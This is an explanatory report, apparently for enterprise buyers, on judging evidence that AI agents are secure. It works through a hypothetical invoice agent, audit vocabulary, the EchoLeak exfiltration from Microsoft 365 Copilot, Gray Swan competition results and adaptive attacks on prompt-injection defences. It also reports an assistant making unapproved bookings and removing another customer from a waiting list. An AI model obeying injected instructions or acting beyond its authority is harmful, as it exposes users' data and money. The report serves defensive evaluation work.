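# Evidence Enterprises Need Before Trusting Security Frameworks for AI Agents

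## What counts as evidence that an AI agent is secure

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as sending mail, querying databases or running code. Suppliers offer buyers many kinds of assurance that their agents are secure, including descriptions of their defences, results of staged attacks, audit reports and certificates. Some may show only that the supplier wrote a policy, while others may show that an outsider spent a week trying to break the agent and failed. Telling them apart requires some terms, most of which predate AI, and an example to apply them to.

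### An agent that reads invoices and starts payments

Suppose a company hands its supplier invoices to an agent. The agent reads the accounts mailbox, opens each invoice, looks up the matching order in a database and starts a payment through the bank's software. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes such a system as a large language model (LLM) combined with external tools, external data, memory and planning workflows. Here the mailbox and the order database supply the data, and the bank's software is the main tool to worry about. A chatbot that misreads an invoice only produces a wrong sentence, but this agent can pay the wrong person because it has access to the bank's software.

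The guidance includes a similar invented case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions, including permission to approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

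Prompt injection is text that an attacker puts where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker may not even need to compromise a tool, since anyone can email an accounts mailbox. For example, an ordinary-looking invoice might include a line in white type telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks and to pay the new account today.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that it is dangerous to compare the two flaws, as programmers tend to do. SQL injection, known for nearly thirty years, lets text from a web form run as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the user's text, so the database never runs that text as a command, whatever it contains. An LLM has no such separation,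 because it receives the company's instructions and a stranger's invoice as one sequence of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or part of one). Developers can filter incoming text, train the model to favour its operator's instructions, or mark which passages are data. These measures lower the odds of a successful attack, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nothing will ever remove the flaw the way parameterised queries removed SQL injection. He calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can steer into misusing privileges the outsider doesn't have.

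A reviewer can mostly rule out SQL injection by reading the code and confirming that every query is parameterised. No similar review can rule out attacks through the mail that the invoice agent reads, so a buyer has to ask how often such attacks succeed and how much damage a successful one can do.

Limits on the damage an agent can do are often easier to verify, because ordinary code can enforce them. David C recommends concentrating on such safeguards and cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. No company lets strangers who email it start payments, so a model reading strangers' email should not be able to either. Applied strictly, the rule would not allow the invoice agent at all. A looser version lets the agent draft payments, while ordinary code rejects any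 payment to an account number not already on the supplier's record and an employee approves the rest. Changes to that record must then be made in a system the agent cannot access.

Layered security, or defence in depth, places several defences in sequence so that an attack must pass all of them to succeed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it, with controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system. How much protection the layers add depends on whether the same attacks get past each of them. Suppose a mail filter misses one malicious message in ten, and one in ten would succeed against the model. If the two failures are unrelated, one attack in a hundred gets through. If the wording that gets past the filter also works on the model, which is plausible when the filter is itself a language model, the figure can be as high as one in ten. A buyer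 can't tell from a list of layers which figure is closer to the truth. The account-number check is a different kind of layer because an attacker's wording can't change the result of comparing two numbers.

Agents also exceed their authority when no attacker is present. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. An invoice agent that resists every malicious email could still exceed its authority, for example by splitting a payment to keep each part under a limit.

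### Two things called a security framework

A security framework for agents can be a product or a document. The product is software that enforces controls. For the invoice agent, it might be a gateway between the agent and the bank that refuses payments to unknown accounts. The buyer relies on the code working, on someone having configured it for the company's suppliers, and on the agent having no other route to the bank.

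A framework document lists controls or procedures but does not enforce them, for example by blocking a payment. Its reader has to rely on the supplier to have followed the list, and on whoever checked. Two well-known examples are the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors can evaluate an AI system against either, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, though both are mostly about governance. Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY told the magazine that auditors have to supplement such frameworks, because a system that performs heart surgery needs a very different level of precision from one that books holidays.

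Documents written specifically for agents are even newer. Early in 2026, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) expected a new NIST initiative on agents to cover testing, evaluation and assurance, among other areas. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that the UK's NCSC published interim advice on agents on 20 August and was still preparing formal guidance. A supplier that claims to follow such guidance may well be telling the truth, but the guidance doesn't provide for anyone to check.

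### Who checks, and what the check is called

The usual vocabulary for checks comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard better known by its number, ISO/IEC 17000. It sorts checks by who carries them out:

- A first-party check is one by the organisation that provides the thing, or that is itself the thing under examination. The invoice agent's supplier has its own engineers attack it.
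- A second-party check is one by somebody with a user's interest in it. The company thinking of buying the agent runs attacks in a trial account.
- A third-party check is one by somebody independent of the provider and with no user's interest. A laboratory that neither sells nor uses the agent tests it.

ISO/IEC still class a check as first-party when an outside consultant does it on the supplier's behalf and under its control. If a supplier commissions a staged attack, picks the targets and decides whether anyone sees the results, the test is arguably a first-party check, even though another firm carried it out. The definitions depend on control and interest, not payment, so a certifier paid by the supplier can still count as a third party, which is a reason to ask about money separately.

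The same standard has names for what the checker does.

| Term | Meaning in ISO/IEC 17000 | Example with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure | A laboratory sends 500 invoices with hidden instructions and counts the payments that result |
| Audit | Gathering information and evaluating it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand | An auditor compares the log of permission changes with the supplier's written rule on who may make them |
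| Attestation | Issuing a statement, after a decision, that the object meets the requirements | The supplier signs a declaration that the agent meets a published list of controls |
| Certification | Attestation by a third party | An independent body certifies that one release of the agent meets a published standard |
| Accreditation | Third-party attestation that a body doing such checks is competent, impartial and consistent | An accreditation body confirms that the certifier is fit to certify agents |

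*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST guide to this vocabulary, describes a test as a way to develop information that somebody may later use as the basis for an attestation. If 3 of the 500 invoices produce a payment, the laboratory reports 3, and someone else decides whether that is acceptable under a requirement written beforehand. Carnahan and Phelps also note that accreditation bodies, at the top of the hierarchy, vouch for their own compliance with the standard that governs them, although in some systems staff from similar bodies assess one another.

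Accountants use "attestation" more narrowly. Under *AT Section 101*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, a certified public accountant reports on subject matter, or on an assertion about it, for which another party is responsible. A supplier that vouches for its own agent has therefore made an attestation only in the ISO sense. Software buyers mostly meet the accountants' version, in reports such as SOC 2. From here on, "attestation" means an independent practitioner's signed opinion on whether an organisation's claims about its controls are fairly stated, and "self-declaration" means the supplier's own signed statement.

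### Five questions

A buyer can put the same five questions to any of these documents, whatever its title.

1. **What exactly is claimed?** "Our agent is secure" gives nobody anything to check. "An attacker who controls an incoming email cannot cause a payment to an account outside the supplier list" does. David C advises wariness of any product whose makers claim it can "stop" prompt injection, and more interest in suppliers who understand how theirs reduces the risk.

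2. **What object was examined?** Carnahan and Phelps give the case of a coffee pot. If the aim is confidence in its electrical safety, a standard that covers only the cord will not do, because the heating element can still hurt someone. An audit of the supplier's offices and cloud hosting may be the cord. The heating element is the agent reading a stranger's email with the bank's software within reach. A certificate may also cover a management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which the supplier controls a risk, and no product at all.

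3. **Who examined it, and who paid?** It also matters who drew the boundaries. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit-software company Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that, with no comprehensive framework for AI, the vendor first has to work out which risks it is trying to mitigate, and that this later helps determine the criteria. Supkis Cheek calls the process "scope negotiation". There is nothing improper in it, but the buyer was not in the room.

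4. **What was actually tested?** The checker may have read a policy, looked at a settings page, sampled a year of records or attacked the running agent. All of these can sit behind the same word, "assessed".

5. **How long does the result stay valid after the agent changes?** ISO/IEC have a term, surveillance, for repeating checks so that a statement stays valid, and the body that issued a statement can suspend or withdraw it. A yearly repeat suits a product that changes yearly. The invoice agent's supplier may swap the underlying model on a Tuesday, and the buyer may connect a new tool on Wednesday. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to evaluate agents continuously, under changes of model, tools and access. So the buyer needs to know which changes oblige someone to test again, as well as the date on which the certificate runs out.

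### Design, operating and adversarial evidence

The answer to the fourth question matters most. Take one control on the invoice agent: an employee must approve every payment above €5,000.

Design evidence shows that a control exists and would do its job if it worked as described. For example, an auditor looks at the settings on a given day, finds an approval rule and judges it suitable. A SOC 2 Type 1 report gives this kind of evidence. *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), from the AI model evaluator METR, is an opinion on the design of the security controls around one of METR's platforms "as of August 1, 2025", so it is not evidence about any later date.

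Operating evidence shows that a control worked over a period. For example, an auditor might sample forty payments above €5,000 from the past year and find an approval for each. A SOC 2 Type 2 report provides this kind of evidence, usually for a period of six to twelve months, according to Deloitte's *Providing assurance through SOC reports*. A Type 2 report also describes the auditor's tests and their results. ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers the design and operation of security controls for a company's managed IT service from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025. Its title page cites AT-C 205, the section of the US attestation standards on examinations. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) describes the other levels of service, reviews and agreed-upon procedures. These come under different sections, so a buyer can use the section number to quickly identify the kind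 of engagement the supplier bought.

Adversarial evidence shows what happens when somebody tries to get past the control. A tester might split a €9,800 invoice into two of €4,900 to stay under the approval threshold, or hide text in an invoice that leads the agent to write a reassuring summary for the employee, who then approves the payment. The second attack leaves an approval on file, so an auditor who sampled that payment would conclude that the control had worked as designed. A buyer can't tell from a year of clean records alone whether the control is strong or whether no serious attacker tested it that year.

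Adversarial evidence still does not replace the other kinds. Testers may fail to get around the approval rule in March, but if an administrator switches it off in May because month-end work is running late, only operating evidence would reveal the change.

Tests of agents are also still crude. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that results may shift with minor changes of wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions, to the point where reliable validation becomes "nearly impossible". Agents may behave differently while being evaluated, and the same prompt can produce different actions on different runs. A successful attack is therefore much more informative than a failed one. If a hidden line in an invoice gets an agent to move money, that version of the agent is vulnerable, whatever certificates it has. Five hundred failed attacks show only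 that those attacks failed against that version with those tools attached. For now, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying invoices hardly fits that description, so a company that uses agents for it needs better evidence than most.

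## How Microsoft 365 Copilot's layered defences failed in the EchoLeak case

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Like the invoice agent, it reads mail that anyone can send. It can also access an employee's files, chats and inbox, which a stranger should never see. Microsoft protects it with several layers of defence, which it has described publicly. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI systems, found that a single email could extract company data despite those layers. They called the attack EchoLeak.

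### The layers and their purposes

Microsoft (2025) described its approach in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, published in July, the month after EchoLeak became public. The post distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does.

Two of the probabilistic defences are meant to keep the model from obeying outside text. One is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The other is Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request, for example by putting a special character between the words. A third defence, Prompt Shields, is a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) that checks for injected instructions before they can influence the answer.

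Microsoft expects some injections to get past all three, so the other layers limit the damage. Permissions restrict Copilot to what its user may read, and a customer's administrators can exclude sensitive files. Filters on Copilot's output block known ways of getting data out, such as images. A browser fetches images automatically, and the address it requests can contain stolen text. Some actions also need a person's consent. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

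### What EchoLeak got past

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account of the attack. An attacker sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary office instructions. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the email's instructions, and puts the most sensitive information available to it into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser requests the image, which sends the data to the attacker. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee only has to use Copilot as usual.

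| Layer | Purpose | What happened in EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and Spotlighting | Keep the model from obeying outside text | Ravia does not discuss them, but the model obeyed the email |
| Classifier | Catch injected instructions | Missed the email |
| Permissions | Limit Copilot to what the user may read | Held, but the user's own data was the target |
| Link and image filter | Remove outside addresses from answers | Missed some ways of writing them |
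| Browser rule (content security policy) | Load images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service passed the request on to the attacker |
| Human confirmation | Get consent for risky actions | Played no part, since showing an answer needs no consent |

Copilot also normally cites the sources for its answers. Ravia counts this as another safeguard that failed, because Copilot followed the email's instruction not to mention it.

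The failures of the output filter and the browser rule are more surprising because both are ordinary deterministic code. Such code guarantees protection only in the cases its developers anticipated. The filter removed links in the usual format but missed less common formats. The browser rule blocked unapproved sites, but the approved list included a service that would fetch an outside address on request.

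According to Ravia, the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, meaning the text it had gathered for the conversation. That could include chat history, emails, Teams messages and files from OneDrive or SharePoint. One successful attack would therefore not have exposed a whole mailbox, but Copilot is designed to gather whatever is relevant, and the attacker's email asked for the most sensitive part.

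*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a later case study, blames the classifier, the link filter and the browser rule, and concludes that each failed under "modest adversarial pressure". "Modest" seems unfair, since Aim's team spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Reddy and Gujral worked from public data and ran no experiments, so their claim that the defences they list would have stopped the attack is reasoned but untested. Their most convincing proposal is to keep mail from unknown senders out of answers about internal projects. This removes the attacker's way in, but it also makes the assistant ignore some relevant mail.

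### The repair, and whether anyone was harmed

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Goldman, Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. It finished the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory for the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was on the "(very) high side", partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

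During those five months, Microsoft knew of a working attack that its customers did not know about. Keeping quiet was reasonable, since publishing the details would have helped other attackers, but a supplier's public description of its defences can therefore lag well behind what the supplier knows. Customers may not have been able to do much even if they had known. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, although Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk, which suggests that some other configuration was safer.

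GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the flaw's entry in a public vulnerability database, includes two severity scores out of 10. Microsoft gave the flaw in its own product 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both organisations rated the attack as remote, easy and requiring no user action. Microsoft's score is higher because it judged that the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component and includes some tampering with data.

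Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected customers. Ravia knew of no victims either, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation three days after the advisory. These reports are probably not independent, because Microsoft runs the service and was best placed to see an attack. Customers often have limited ability to detect such thefts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (*Compositional Threat Analysis*, 2026) describes a related attack on ChatGPT's research agent, in which the data left from the provider's side, so the victim company's own monitoring might never have detected it. Nobody is likely to have used EchoLeak against a customer, but buyers have to rely mainly on Microsoft's statement.

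Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak and another after it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 attack in which a phishing email led Copilot to collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link for the user to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. SearchLeak, which researchers at the security firm Varonis found in Copilot's enterprise search, followed in June 2026. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that one click on a genuine Microsoft link made Copilot search the victim's mail. A safeguard neutralised the resulting image only after the browser had requested it, and an approved Microsoft service, this time Bing, passed the request on to the attacker. Microsoft fixed this on its servers too and reported no misuse.

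Microsoft wrote in its July 2025 post that when a flaw is reported, it also looks for variants. Despite any changes it made to approved services after EchoLeak, at least one could still relay data to an outsider a year later.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a product has three layers of defence, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, then out of 10,000 malicious emails, 1,000 pass the first layer, 100 pass the second and 10 pass the third, which is 0.1% of the total.

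Now suppose an attack that gets past one layer has a 70% chance of getting past each later one. The first layer still lets through 1,000 of the 10,000 emails, but 700 of those pass the second and 490 pass the third. That is 4.9% of the emails (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7), 49 times as many as if the layers failed independently.

Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference. In the second case, the second layer would still miss 1,000 emails if tested on all 10,000: 700 of the 1,000 that the first layer missed, and 300 of the 9,000 that it caught. The vendor could truthfully report that every layer stops 90% of attacks, whether the product lets through 10 emails or 490. A diagram of the layers and their order would also be the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, someone has to send the same attacks through the whole chain and record what each layer misses.

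The gap matters more when an attacker can keep trying. If each email had an independent chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once at the lower rate and a 99.3% chance at the higher one.

Real attempts are not independent either. VentureBeat reported results from the February 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a test where the model operated a graphical interface, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, attackers would almost certainly have succeeded long before the 200th, so some cases evidently resist repetition. After 200 attempts, the success rate with the safeguards was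 still 73% of the rate without them. This figure is not directly comparable to the 70% in the example, because it counts success over many attempts, but it shows how little an extra layer may help when an attacker can keep trying. The same attack failed all 200 times in a constrained coding environment, so the figures also depend heavily on what the agent is doing.

The defences in EchoLeak appear to have shared weaknesses. The classifier and the main model both had to judge the purpose of ordinary language, and wording that looked harmless to the classifier still worked as an instruction to the main model. The filter had the same gap for links and images, so finding it once was enough to defeat both protections.

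The browser rule failed for an unrelated reason, though, and the researchers had to search for that weakness separately. A percentage describes this sort of failure badly, because a rule in ordinary code stops every attack until somebody finds a gap, and then any attack that uses the gap gets through. Since a patient attacker can work through the layers one at a time, a test by someone who knows the defences is more useful than counting the layers.

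### What a supplier's own statement is good for

Microsoft's account of its defences is still useful. In it, Microsoft describes the actual product, distinguishes the layers that offer guarantees from those that only make attacks less likely to succeed, and admits that some injections will get through. An attentive buyer could have used it to ask which links the output filter covers and which sites the browser trusts. A supplier can also update such an account within days of changing the product, without waiting for an auditor. The supplier can be legally liable for false statements in it, to an extent that depends on the jurisdiction and the contract.

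Liability has little force, however, if a statement is too vague to be false. On its undated security page for 365 Copilot, Microsoft states that it removes "unnecessary" routes by which data could leave. EchoLeak used a route that Microsoft presumably thought necessary, so the statement could have been true even while Copilot was vulnerable. Microsoft also states that it hired Casaba Security to test nine versions of Copilot across its office products, and that it resolved the findings. It doesn't give the test's date, the number of attacks or their success rate. Customers can download the assessment report from Microsoft's Service Trust Portal, and buyers should do so before giving the test any weight.

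A useful declaration for the invoice agent would name the release, the underlying model and the connected tools. It might then state that the supplier sent the agent 2,000 malicious test invoices, that the mail filter missed 200, that the model followed the instructions in 140 of those, and that the account-number check rejected all 140 payments. It would also state that nobody had tested instructions hidden in images, and commit the supplier to repeating the test after any change of model. A buyer could then calculate that the filter stopped 90% of the attacks, that the model followed 70% of those the filter missed, and that only the account-number check prevented the 140 payments. The figures are also specific enough for a court or a customer to check.

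The declaration should also specify which defences the buyer's licence includes, because two companies using Copilot can have different ones. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced an email filter that quarantines messages containing prompt injections. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), the filter is on by default only for customers with certain higher-tier licences. Alerts about attempted injections also depend on the licence, as Microsoft explains in its governance guidance for Copilot.

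### Two statements from the summer of 2026

In a post of 30 June, Microsoft (2026) describes a hypothetical attack on an agent similar to the one that pays invoices. A finance team connects its agent to an outside tool that checks suppliers' bank details. Someone alters the tool's description, which the agent reads to decide how to use it, and the new wording leads the agent to attach a summary of thirty unpaid invoices to its next request. Microsoft recommends its own products at four points: restricting which tools the agent can use, inspecting their descriptions, blocking or requiring approval for sensitive transfers, and connecting the logs afterwards. The advice is practical but includes no figures for how often any of these measures stops the attack, and much of the protection depends on the customer configuring it.

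Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. The Decoder reports that attacks on the model as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A buyer learns which version was tested, how many attempts attackers made and how the previous version did, and one of the tests came from an outside firm. But these tests measure the model, and an invoice agent built on Opus 5 would add a mailbox, a database and the bank's software, which the browser scenarios don't cover. Its buyer would want numbers like Anthropic's and attention to the surrounding system like Microsoft's, both for the finished agent.

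Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, another 2026 post, describes a method that labels data so that anything drawing on untrusted text stays untrusted, and ordinary code checks the labels before the agent acts. Microsoft calls its support for this in GitHub's command-line coding assistant experimental and acknowledges that it does not yet cover every tool. The method could block a theft like EchoLeak by treating a link to an outside site as a public channel. But as Microsoft describes it, this applies to sites missing from an approved list, and EchoLeak went through a service that was on the list. Buyers should ask who maintains the list and whether anyone has checked what the approved services will fetch.

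## What red-team tests of agents show and how to read them

Most figures that suppliers publish about prompt injection come from red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The usual result is an attack success rate, which is either the share of attack attempts that succeeded or the share of attack scenarios in which the attacker succeeded. In one large competition, the same model had a rate of 0.5% by attempt and 35% by scenario, so a buyer needs to know how testers measured a rate before comparing it with another.

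### The Gray Swan competition

The security firm Gray Swan ran that competition in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts against agents built on 13 leading models. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model.

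Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and let the participant write one piece of text that the agent would read. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent email, and the participant controlled a marketing message in the inbox. To win, the participant had to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all scenarios, ordinary code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most, a language model also checked that the agent's answer gave the user no hint of it.

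Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates look low partly because they include all failed drafts, including those by beginners. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The rates are also lower because an attack had to be hidden to count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, hidden or not, in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, and the more robust models did so in 1% to 3%. Attacks that aren't hidden can still do harm, since a company whose invoice agent has paid a thief may have lost the money even if an employee notices the next day.

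A rate per attempt is also a poor guide to how often an attack will work once an attacker has found it. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. At 0.5%, an attacker needs about 200 attempts on average to find an attack that works on Opus 4.5, but can then send it to every company with a similar agent and expect it to work on many of them. Finding an attack does require feedback, which the competitors had. If the product is on general sale, an attacker can get feedback by buying a licence and practising in private.

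Attackers can also practise on a different model from the one they are targeting. Gray Swan reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others, while none of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template, which described the model as being inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If the invoice agent uses one company's model to read the mail and another's to check the result, the two layers probably share weaknesses, although Gray Swan tested the models as agents, not as checkers.

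Some of the rules favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation so far and knew the exact action to aim for. Gray Swan had also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally protect their models. But each attack was limited to a single message. In an earlier Gray Swan challenge, the subject of *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), attackers could hold a conversation, and one got an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records. Dziemian and colleagues treat their own rates as an upper limit for single-message attacks, not as a forecast for products in use.

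Gray Swan has rerun the competition several times in 2026. It has also started a three-week bug bounty on agents in production, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The bounty should give buyers more evidence about complete products.

The competition was not fully independent. Model developers sponsored it and helped design the scenarios, and Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed it. But participants saw only random names for the models, and both government institutes received the full data. There is little reason to doubt the ranking, though it compares models with their filters off.

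### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used such attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had first appeared with success rates near zero. For four of them, the figures compare as follows:

| Defence | Success rate of fixed or weaker attacks | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
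|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Near zero | Every case tested |

The low figures for MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel came from their developers. Nasr and colleagues measured the 1% themselves, using a standard set of attacks. Of the other eight defences, PIGuard did best, with adaptive attacks succeeding 71% of the time. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against each of the remaining seven, including Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google.

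Spotlighting is only one of Microsoft 365 Copilot's defenses, so Copilot as a whole may do much better than these figures. But if a supplier claims that Spotlighting cuts the attack success rate to 1%, the buyer should ask which attacks it was tested against.

The high rates count cases in which a determined attacker's search eventually found a working attack, so they are not comparable with Gray Swan's rates per attempt. The automated searches had a lot of computing power, and some could see a filter's confidence score for having caught an attack, which an outsider normally can't. Attackers can succeed without these advantages. In a separate contest with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people with less information together beat all 40 challenges. On a subset of cases that both attempted, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people collectively succeeded 100% of the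 time. A supplier that has only run automated attacks has probably underestimated its risk.

Nasr and colleagues mostly tested the defences one at a time, but report that combining several filters did not stop their attacks. They still consider filters worth having because many real attackers reuse wording from known attacks.

### How far success rates have fallen

Anthropic's models have improved quickly on Gray Swan's benchmark, a collection of attacks from its competitions that had worked on many models. Anthropic published these results in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026:

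| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The attack success rate within 15 attempts fell by 85% in under three months. On a single attempt, 2.5% of attacks in an earlier collection succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the 2025 competition. The rate for Fable 5.1 is 25 times lower, but this is only a rough comparison because the collections differ.

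Other developers' models did much worse on the same benchmark. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most. For a buyer, the choice of model inside the agent may matter more than a few months of progress. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 found few failures when attacks came directly through chat and more when they came through tools and outside content, as they would for an invoice agent.

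The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 comes from attacks that people wrote against other models. Anthropic explains that models targeted in the competitions do worse on the benchmark because participants tailored attacks to them. It now leaves those models out of its results, which makes the comparison fairer. But the 1.0% doesn't measure how Fable 5.1 would do against an attacker who spent a month on it.

New attacks can change the result even when the model stays the same. In July, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5, compared with 4.8% in Anthropic's September table. In between, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results. It had also started testing with classifiers that hand some requests to an older model, but it found that these handovers made no real difference to robustness, so the new attacks are the likelier explanation for the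 increase.

Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's June system card, reports figures for adaptive attacks on coding agents. With 200 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and 2.09% of the time against the older Opus 4.8. So the improvement extends beyond old attacks. However, even the September figures describe a superseded model, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November.

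### What a clean test result allows

Suppose the invoice agent's supplier reports 3,000 attacks and no successes. The true success rate, p, may still be above zero. If the attacks are a random sample of those the agent will face, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. For 3,000 attacks, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. At any higher rate, all 3,000 would fail less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 0.1%.

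If attacks fail in all n tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on their success rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 500 invoice tests with no successful attacks, the bound is 0.6%. In July, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, so the bound is about 2.3% of scenarios.

Even if each attack has only a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts will probably succeed at least once. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate per attempt. With p at 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, it is 63%, and sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing. 3,000 clean tests can't rule out a success rate of nearly 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test results alone can't establish that. To show that the attacker's chance over 1,000 attempts is below 5%, the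 supplier would need about 58,000 clean tests.

Real attempts are not fully independent, so the formula can overstate the risk. Attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded 0.6% of the time on a single attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts an 8.6% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 6.5%. The estimate is still close enough for a buyer who wants to know whether a risk is nearer 1% or 50%.

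The assumption that the attacks are a random sample is a bigger problem. Suppose the supplier's 3,000 attacks are 300 rewordings each of ten ideas, and the agent reliably recognises all ten. The evidence is then closer to ten tests than to 3,000, and ten tests without a successful attack are consistent with an attack success rate of up to 26%. (The 3/n shortcut, which is less accurate for small n, gives 30%.) The supplier may also have trained the model or tuned its filter on the same public attacks, in which case a clean result mainly shows that the training or tuning worked on those attacks.

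Even a large and varied set has this problem, because attackers don't choose at random. They discard what fails, keep what works, and can look for attacks that nobody put in the set. Running more tests from the old set can't bound the success rate of a new attack. That is how the measured attack success rate against Spotlighting could rise from 1% to over 95% without any change to the defence. The 3/n bound can rule out excessive claims, such as "99.99% secure" based on 500 tests, but it applies only to attacks like those tested.

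A fixed set of tests is still useful because the supplier can rerun it after every model change to catch old weaknesses that have returned.

### What to look for in a red-team report
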